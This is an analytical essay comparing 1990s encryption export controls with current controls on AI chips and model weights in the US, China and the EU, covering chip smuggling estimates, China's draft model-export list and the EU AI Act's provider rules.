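The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991. People posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. PGP kept spreading during the investigation, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. From 1992 the program used IDEA, a cipher with 128-bit keys that researchers had developed in Switzerland, so the US government was trying to stop Americans from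 exporting an encryption method that was already available abroad.

Companies with more to lose followed the rules. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a version with 128-bit encryption for the US and Canada and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French computer scientist broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 computers. A free Australian program called Fortify later restored full-strength encryption to the export browser, though most users presumably never heard of it.

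In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan for adding "recovery" features, which would let the authorities obtain keys.

### Bernstein and the end of most controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. Published technology was generally excluded from export controls, but the government did not apply that exclusion to encryption code in electronic form.

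A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. In May 1999 an appeals court panel ruled two to one that the export licensing rules were unconstitutional, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another and the rules let officials block publication with no firm deadline and no court review.

*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals panel limited its ruling to source code, and the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then changed the rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a final appeals ruling on the new ones.

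The new rules came out on 14 January 2000. Companies could export strong encryption to most private customers once the government had reviewed the product, but they had to report the exports afterwards. The government kept the power to review sales to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern", according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Programmers could also post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government.

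The Bernstein case was one of several sources of pressure. Software companies had lobbied for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that committees in both houses of Congress approved encryption bills in 1999, but the bills went no further.

### Counting foreign encryption products

Much of the argument depended on whether foreigners could get strong encryption without American help. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 countries outside the US, up from 656 in December 1997. The UK made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 used a cipher the researchers classed as strong.

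To find the products, the researchers posted requests on newsgroups and mailing lists and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web. They added what they found to a database that one of their companies had started in 1993. Part of the increase since 1997 could therefore come from better searching.

The count shows that foreign suppliers existed, but not how many people used their products, because it counts every product equally. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, the company that then owned PGP. But the researchers listed every product by name in an appendix, so opponents could check the count.

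George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the study arguably contributed to the change in the export rules. That is plausible, but the university is assessing its own work.

### Did the controls fail?

On one reading, the encryption controls failed completely. Anyone who wanted PGP could get it, and foreign companies won business that American companies had to refuse. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 government advisory report on Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998, Brokat had half of the European market.

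The other reading is that much of the controls' effect was on people who never thought about encryption. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and American companies made most of that software. A 1996 study by Commerce and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that the controls may have discouraged US companies from improving security in general-purpose software. If so, a spy agency that collects messages in bulk could have benefited for years, even though a careful terrorist or banker could avoid the weak products.

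It is hard to tell how much of the delay the controls caused. Americans could legally use strong encryption throughout the 1990s, but most did not encrypt their email either, which suggests that people weren't very interested. But some companies may have sold the same weak product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions, in which case the controls held Americans back too. Most web page loads were not encrypted until about 2017, long after the rules had changed, so cost and inconvenience must explain a good deal of the delay.

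Both readings can be right, because the controls did little to keep strong encryption from people who looked for it but probably reduced the number who used it without looking for it.

### The flaws that export versions left behind

The weak versions also did damage long after 2000. Servers and browsers from the 1990s had to support export-grade encryption to communicate with foreign users, and many programmers never removed it.

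In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let someone who controlled part of a connection, such as a public wifi network, trick some browsers into accepting a 512-bit export-grade key. Breaking one of these keys took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Their length can't be compared with those of the keys above, which work differently. Two months later, another group announced Logjam, a similar flaw in a different method of agreeing on keys. Logjam affected about 8% of the million most popular websites that offered encrypted connections.

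The weak export versions were meant for foreigners, but they left Americans vulnerable as well, and the harm to Americans continued for 15 years after the policy ended.

### How many chips reached China anyway

Nvidia responded to the chip controls by designing a weaker chip for export, the H20, much as Netscape had weakened its product under the encryption rules. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Commerce restricted them too in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Commerce lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports.

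Smugglers supplied some of the chips that Nvidia could not sell to China. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly low thousands, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. These estimates for 2024 combined public evidence with a model that multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold.

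Epoch AI, a research institute, has since used two methods to make a more detailed estimate in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

For the first, it added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which brought the total to about 530,000.

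The second method, which followed CNAS in starting from the sellers, gave about 700,000. Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Suppose that investigators have found 150,000 H100-equivalents that really did reach China:

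if they detected 80% of the total: 150,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 190,000

if they detected 25%: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

if they detected 10%: 150,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5 million

Epoch AI's middle estimate of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chips. Its results are close to those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, which published an estimate in 2025. This agreement provides less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS.

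### Smuggled chips and lawful supply

According to Epoch AI, the publicly alleged total of almost 300,000 is about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or produced itself. The lawful supply must therefore be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which allows a rough comparison:

| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled | Lawful supply | Smuggled share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
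| Low | 290,000 | 1.2 million | 19% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 1.2 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |

Even the low estimate is a serious leak, but the middle estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which would bring China's total share to about 9%. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Prices suggest that demand in China was much higher than supply. Smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one batch that cost about $50 million reportedly resold for $103 million. A laboratory that pays double gets half as much computing for its money. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says buyers pay these prices because Nvidia's chips are faster and more plentiful than the legal alternatives and have better software.

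Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls will largely fail to slow China even if enforcement improves, because developers can get more out of each chip with better algorithms. DeepSeek, for example, produced a strong model cheaply with limited hardware. This is a good reason not to expect a complete block, but developers with better algorithms can still do more with more chips, and the reported delays to Chinese models in late 2026 suggest that hardware still matters.

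### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

Two cases make up about 89% of the smuggling that Epoch AI counted, so stopping a few large operations could make a big difference.

The larger case involves servers made by Super Micro, a US company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a Super Micro co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. The only arrivals the indictment states explicitly are $510 million worth of servers over two months in 2025, but Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of the $2.5 billion total arrived. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*,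 2026). The third defendant was still a fugitive in March (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*).

The other case, Megaspeed, is far less certain. This data-centre company in Singapore imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspectors could account for only about 86,000. No charges over this were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Excluding Megaspeed lowers the alleged total from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

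Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because inspectors got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang still defended his earlier statements that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

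Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a smuggler and had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department found no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Rise More Than 5.5%* (2026).

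Weak enforcement may explain part of the leak. Insiders accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of impeding investigations, and one said cases "died inside Commerce", according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). The department says it handled the Megaspeed inquiry "strictly by the book". According to Miller & Chevalier, it has also asked for a $215 million budget increase for fiscal 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

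### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, it was generally legal for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia, so they didn't need to smuggle them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs a licence too.

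The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed, across one data centre or several linked ones, Morrison Foerster explain. An H100 rates about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is plenty for running a model. It is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and Kimi K3 can run on 16. But on the assumptions used earlier for the AI Diffusion Rule, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 760 H100s more than ten years. The rule therefore mostly restricts large-scale training and very large services, and a small Chinese company can still rent enough chips to use a model.

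The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to recommend products and posts.

Rented chips should be easier to control than smuggled ones. The company renting them out has a known address, and it usually has other customers and needs more Nvidia chips, so it has a lot to lose. It can also cut off a customer immediately, whereas a smuggled chip in Shenzhen keeps working for years. But it is difficult to find out who the customer really is, as Anthropic discovered with MiniMax's shell company.

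Morrison Foerster confirms that the same rule removed the classification for model weights from the export control list. The US has therefore tightened control over the machines that run models while giving up its general control over the weights.

### What weights have in common with each

| | Encryption software | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | About $31,000 per chip in the Super Micro case | Almost nothing |
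| Suppliers | Hundreds, in dozens of countries | One dominant designer and very few advanced factories | A small number of leading developers, mostly in the US and China |
| Detection | Very difficult | Possible with inspections and shipping records | Very difficult for the file, easier for large-scale use |
| Loss of value with age | Slow | Over several years | Often within a year, compared with the best models |
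| Support needed | Little | Electricity, cooling, networks and software | Little from the developer, but suitable hardware |

Weights are most like encryption software in how they spread. Stopping half of all smuggled chips halves the extra computing power China gets, but stopping half of all people carrying a weight file achieves almost nothing, because the file can be copied once it arrives. A drive with Kimi K3 on it also looks like any other drive, while a server with eight AI processors weighs more than 100 kilograms and needs a great deal of electricity. Smugglers have still moved hundreds of thousands of chips, so even conspicuous hardware can get through if inspectors don't look for it.

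Model weights are more like chips than encryption software in that few suppliers can produce them. A few good programmers could write an encryption program from published descriptions of a cipher, which is how dozens of countries came to have their own. A small team can't build a leading AI model that way, because training one takes thousands of processors and a lot of money. A government that persuades every leading developer to keep its weights closed could therefore limit their spread in a way that was never possible with encryption software. But the US government can't do this alone while Chinese companies publish models that are only months behind the leading ones.

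Delay is also more useful for controlling weights than it was for encryption, because models become outdated sooner. A strong cipher from 1992 could still protect messages decades later, so someone who got PGP once had most of what they needed. Chips stay useful for several years, and dealers in China were still selling Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, in 2024. A leaked model may be far behind the best ones within a year, although it keeps any dangerous abilities it had.

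A model's size matters most for the hardware needed to run it. The smaller Llama 3.2 vision model runs on a laptop, so an export control on it would probably fail, as the control on PGP did. Kimi K3 needs a powerful server, so chip controls can still limit how many people use it even after everyone has the weights.

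## Government control over publishing open weights

Once the public can download a model like Kimi K3, a government can restrict only the machines and services that people use to run it. Before publication, a single company holds the file, so a government can keep it from everyone else with one order to that company. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and in 2026 China's government began to build this kind of control over publication.

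### The summer talks

Chinese officials had been holding closed-door talks since June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which involved companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

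TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported in July, citing the Financial Times, that Chinese officials were considering a limit on foreign downloads of the most advanced models' weights. Under the limit, people abroad could still use the models online. Companies warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for them to compete globally.

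Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government can already stop the release of an open-weight model, by law or by other means. It allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable. According to Webster, open models benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, helping start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercutting expensive American services. They also suit companies with too few processors to serve every customer while training the next model.

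Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy, because the authorities already check identities online and monitor the platforms that reach many people. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible reason for ending it. A joint US and British assessment found that the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models still lagged significantly, which may explain why officials had not yet acted. If so, their tolerance of Kimi K3 is a poor guide to how they will treat a much stronger model.

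### The October draft

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

The list has two tiers. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. They can export technologies not on the list without a licence if they register the contract.

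Under the draft, China would prohibit the export of models trained on its "core data", a legal category for data that bears on national security. It would restrict models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, whatever their size. According to 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a magazine article, it would also restrict any model that meets at least one of these tests:

- training took 10²⁶ operations or more
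- the model has 2 trillion parameters or more
- its abilities rank in the world's top ten

The first threshold is the same as in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it may catch few Chinese models. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. For illustration, suppose that a 2-trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion of them on each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

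6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about an eighth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but the other two tests would probably apply to most models first. A developer could stay under the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the top-ten test would still apply if the model was good enough.

南风窗 applied the tests to existing models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so of these four, it would restrict only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, and any unpublished version of Qwen3.8-Max.

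As under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could be easier to publish a new model's weights openly than to send them to one foreign customer. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that new open releases would qualify for automatic licences, and in published answers to reporters, the ministry said it would in most cases approve these exports as soon as a company declared them. But a company that gave a restricted, unpublished model to one foreign customer to run would normally need an ordinary licence.

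That makes little sense as a way to keep abilities inside China, but more as a way to keep ownership there. 南风窗 traces the draft partly to a dispute over the ownership of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, China ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again. A rule against unlicensed transfers of technology would let officials intervene before such a sale instead of afterwards.

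### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the licensing rules will apply only once the ministries issue a final list. Until then, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign party take control of the company that owns it. This requirement began on 16 October and also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

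Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translated the post as saying they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", but the Chinese is closer to saying they had completed the release and licensing.

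The difference matters because the ministry announced that companies must register but did not mention any decision by officials. Under a registration system, the government learns what is about to leave the country, but only a licensing system lets it refuse. In practice, the two may differ little, because a company that has just told the ministry which model it plans to publish, and when, is unlikely to go ahead if an official asks it to wait.

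MiniMax confirmed its registration in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The registration covers open release and overseas licensing of some of its recently released and upcoming models. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker because it comes from Yuyuan Tantian's post, and DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters.

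A clear procedure might even increase exports. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of an AI start-up that sells to foreign businesses said smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they did not know the legal limits. The founder expected more developers to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax.

Gradient Flow suggested in July that the earliest real sign of a change would be how the big Chinese developers released their next models. Releases continued, including Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview in November, but at 280 billion parameters that model is far below the size limit. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 would be a better test. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, so Z.ai will need one of the automatic licences if it publishes the weights after the final list takes effect. A late release would still be weak evidence of a change, because a shortage of processors and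 American safeguards against distillation have already delayed the model.

### What each country keeps at home

The Chinese ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Running a restricted model on machines abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website does not, nor does putting a lightweight version on a customer's device. The US order of June 2026 instead restricted use itself, cutting foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

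| Case | China's draft, for a restricted model | US order, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customer uses the model online | No licence | Licence |
| Foreign company runs its own copy abroad | Licence | Licence |
| Foreign employee uses the model at head office | Apparently no licence, since nothing leaves the country | Licence |
| Developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Did not arise, since both models were closed |

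China's design would keep unpublished weights, and control over the companies that make them, in China. Other countries could still benefit from the models, and Chinese companies could keep earning money from them. The US order tried to keep the benefit in the United States as well, but Americans also lost it for most of that time.

The Chinese approach is much easier to comply with, because Moonshot knows whether it has sent a weight file to Jakarta, while Anthropic had no reliable way to know whether a user was a foreigner. But the Chinese approach also leaves more ways for abilities to spread, since a foreign developer could distil a restricted model through its API.

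The Chinese approach would also change what foreign customers depend on. Nobody can switch off a copy of DeepSeek's R1 that a hospital in Turin runs on its own servers. If a future model were available only online, the hospital would have to send patients' data to the developer, which could end the service at any time. (The draft would offer automatic licences for lower-risk arrangements, such as a Chinese company running the model on its own cloud abroad, so the servers could be in Europe.)

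Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft with the AI Diffusion Rule, which treated countries differently. The Chinese thresholds apply to every destination, but the government could still apply them selectively, because it has to approve each case and officials will see the destination on every registration form. The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint projects.

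### Blocking Chinese weights that are already public

US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot had released it. By then the weights were on an American website and other people had copies, so the United States could act only on the organisations that buy, run or distribute them.

Government purchasing is the easiest to control. An agency can refuse to buy products that contain Chinese models and require its suppliers to say which model they use. The main weakness is that suppliers may not know which model they are using. A purchasing rule also doesn't cover private companies that don't sell to the government.

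A ban on hosting would affect far more people, at least for the largest models. Few Americans own a server that can run Kimi K3, so most who use it depend on hosting companies, which are easy for the government to find. It would be harder to stop a customer who rents processors and loads the weights privately, because the cloud company would have to inspect what its customers run.

Commerce has used a similar power before. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the US, but did not penalise people who kept using it. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban would eventually affect existing copies too. Kimi K3 needs no updates, so a copy downloaded in July 2026 will still work in 2030, although better models will probably have replaced it.

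The government could also try to make Hugging Face, a US company, remove the files. As with pirated films, removal would mainly deter casual users, because websites in China and elsewhere could keep offering the weights. Smaller models distilled from Kimi K3 would be even harder to remove, since Hugging Face would first have to recognise them.

A complete ban would have to cover downloading and private use. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have prohibited imports of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. To enforce such a law against individuals, investigators would have to find model weights on personal drives, where they look like any other file. Investigators could catch a few people but have no obvious way to catch most of them.

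Supporters of a ban can reply that it does not need to catch most individuals. Banks, hospitals and power companies generally obey the law, and if they stopped using Chinese models, a hidden flaw in one of those models could do less damage. Chinese developers would also lose American customers. This is a good argument for a ban meant to protect important systems or weaken Chinese companies, but a poor one for a ban meant to stop criminals, who can ignore the law and keep using the copies they have.

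Even a successful American ban would not affect anyone abroad. A programmer in Nairobi could keep using Kimi K3, and American companies selling software there would have to compete without it.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

The US does not require permission to publish weights. On 4 August, the White House showed leading developers a voluntary framework for testing new models before release, but it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

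Irreversibility is a reason to do the opposite, since OpenAI can repair or withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall an open one. The administration might answer that closed models are usually the most capable. People familiar with the framework also said open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

Requiring a licence to publish weights would almost certainly lead to a First Amendment case. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system must decide quickly, allow prompt court review and put the burden of proof on the censor. The appeals panel in the *Bernstein* encryption case objected to export licences for similar reasons.

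The government could argue that weights, unlike source code, are not speech, because nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. This is probably its best argument, but it is incomplete, because researchers study weights to find out how models work, and publishing weights lets other scientists check results.

A court might also take a middle position, as an appeals court did in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that computer code was speech but held that the law could regulate what the code did, and it upheld an order against posting the program or linking to it. A court following that reasoning might uphold a narrow rule for models that had shown specific dangerous abilities, but a rule requiring a licence for every model above a certain size would be harder to defend.

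A court order blocking publication on national security grounds is useful only while nobody else publishes similar information. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. About six months later, the government dropped the case because a newspaper had published similar information. Chinese companies release models a few months behind the leading American companies, so an order against publishing model weights might not be useful for long.

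Blocking foreign weights raises a slightly different issue because Moonshot, a Chinese company in China, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it.

To defend a ban on hosting Kimi K3, the government would probably rely on the TikTok case of January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld a law that forced the Chinese-owned app to change owners or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. That law resembles a hosting ban because it applied to distributors rather than users. But the Court relied mainly on the danger that China would collect data on 170 million Americans. A model can run on an American server without sending anything to China, so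 the government would need another justification, such as evidence of hidden flaws in the weights.

A purchasing rule avoids most of these problems, since agencies can generally choose which software they use themselves.

### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Restricting open weights may simply move the risk elsewhere, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper. If the US stopped its own developers from publishing, people who wanted an open model could choose a Chinese one. If Hugging Face removed a model, people could download it from sites with weaker checks for malicious files. Developers could also move abroad, as Manus did, though Beijing's response shows that a government can make leaving difficult.

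The effect depends on how many people switch and how much more dangerous the alternative is. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model, and that after a restriction 400 give up while 600 switch to another one. If each of the 600 then does 1.5 times as much harm, perhaps because the new model has weaker safeguards, total harm falls by only 10%:

600 × 1.5 = 900

Above about 1.67 times, the restriction makes things worse. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI models. The closest evidence is mixed. American age-verification laws seem to have sent many people to sites that did not check ages, while Britain's broadest piracy block sent some to paid services.

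People can also switch only if a good enough alternative exists. A small language model has hundreds of substitutes, so restricting one is nearly pointless. The most capable models have far fewer. If China refused licences for its best models, American limits on publishing would become more effective, since people would have few equally capable open models to switch to.

Under the existing export rules, a Chinese company needs no licence to publish a large model unless the model uses a listed technology. Once the draft adds large models to the list, companies will have to apply for a licence, and the ministry could start refusing some applications without a new law. So far the ministry has promised to approve them almost immediately, and Chinese developers have strong commercial reasons to press it to keep that promise.

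## AI rules that apply by territory

China and the United States can try to stop models developed there from leaving. The European Union gets most of the strongest models from those two countries, so it regulates them when they arrive. Its AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers that want to avoid the Act's duties therefore have a reason to stay out of that market, and Meta cited uncertainty about the Act when it excluded EU developers from Llama 4.

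### What counts as supplying a model

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the Act, which defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a model, or pays someone else to, and places it on the market under its own name. Someone who gives the model away still counts as a provider if they supply it as part of a commercial activity.

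The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Under the guidelines, a developer can place a model on the EU market by offering an API there, uploading the weights to a public site for download there, or building the model into a chatbot or phone app.

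The EU AI Act requires every model provider to keep technical records for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for following EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

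Open-source models below the higher threshold are exempt from the first two duties, so keeping a smaller open model out of the EU lets its developer avoid only the copyright policy and the training summary. Those may still be the duties it most wants to avoid. MiniMax, for example, is fighting film studios in court over its training data. A developer that excludes a territory probably loses the exemption, because the Commission requires that anyone interested can obtain and use the model, and says that even identity checks must not unfairly discriminate by country of origin.

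Models often reach Europe inside another company's product. If a company outside the EU builds a model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission counts the model as placed on the EU market and normally treats the original developer as its provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products for that market, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider.

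The Act itself contains no such exception. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The court might decide that a company that only built a product using the model cannot be the model's provider, because it neither developed the model nor paid anyone to. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the guidelines do not say how a developer must announce an exclusion, and suggests that they may let developers release models region by region.

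### Four people with the same excluded model

Suppose a developer outside the EU publishes a large language model under a licence that forbids all use and distribution in the EU, including as part of a product.

If a Polish company sells a product built on the model, the company is responsible for meeting the Act's separate requirements for that product. It is less clear who is responsible for the model, because the Commission wrote its exclusion rule for product makers outside the EU market. For those inside it, the guidelines name the developer as provider if the developer made the model available to them. The developer would argue that it did not, because its licence refused permission. If that is enough, the Polish company is probably the provider, since the Commission wants every model in commercial use to have one. But if the company's engineers downloaded the file from the developer's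 own page without any access check, officials could argue that the developer supplied it to them. An access check might therefore be worth having for legal reasons alone, even if some people can get around it.

**A Singapore company sells such a product to EU users.** The exclusion rule covers this case, so the Singapore company becomes the provider and must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European assets, but it could still restrict sales.

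A second Singapore company with a different product might argue that it is not a provider. The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time someone makes a model available on the EU market, and the first company has already done that. EU product law usually avoids this problem by treating each item separately, but models are not produced as separate items.

The Singapore company could also keep its product at home and send only the results to Europe, for instance by ranking job applicants for a client in Lyon and emailing the list. The Act covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but that clause does not mention models. The company might therefore have to follow the rules for hiring systems without anyone having to follow the Act's rules for the model inside.

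**A German student runs a copy at home.** Nobody is responsible, because the student supplies the model to no one and the Act exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes. This looks deliberate, since the Act mainly regulates products. But if the student sets up the model for paid translation work, that could count as putting a system into service. On a literal reading of the guidelines, the student would then become the provider of the entire model, though the Commission seems very unlikely to pursue this.

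**Someone in the EU uploads a modified copy.** Again there may be no provider. The Commission generally treats people who modify a model as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose that the original took 10²⁵ operations and someone retrains it for a week on eight H100 processors, each managing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

8 × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations

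one third of 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The uploader would need about 1,700 times more computing power to become a provider. A hobbyist's upload may not be a commercial activity either. A company that uploads a lightly modified copy to attract customers is harder to classify, because the exclusion rule covers building a model into a product but does not address reposting the weights.

The website is unlikely to be responsible. The guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model as its provider, rather than the company that runs the site. The Act also has a "distributor" category for companies that pass on AI systems, but that category does not cover models.

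### Testing Meta's clause

Meta's clause probably does not meet the Commission's standard. Its exemption for end users lets companies outside the EU sell products containing the model to Europeans, and the Commission requires a developer to exclude such products. If a Singapore company sells a Llama 4 app in Spain, Meta would probably count as the provider of Llama 4. The clause also allows some use within the EU, for example by staff at an American firm's Paris office.

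Meta could argue that it never supplied the model in Europe and that someone else's product should not change that. A court might accept this reading of the Act, even though the guidelines support the opposite one. In Meta's defence, it wrote the clause in September 2024, ten months before the guidelines existed.

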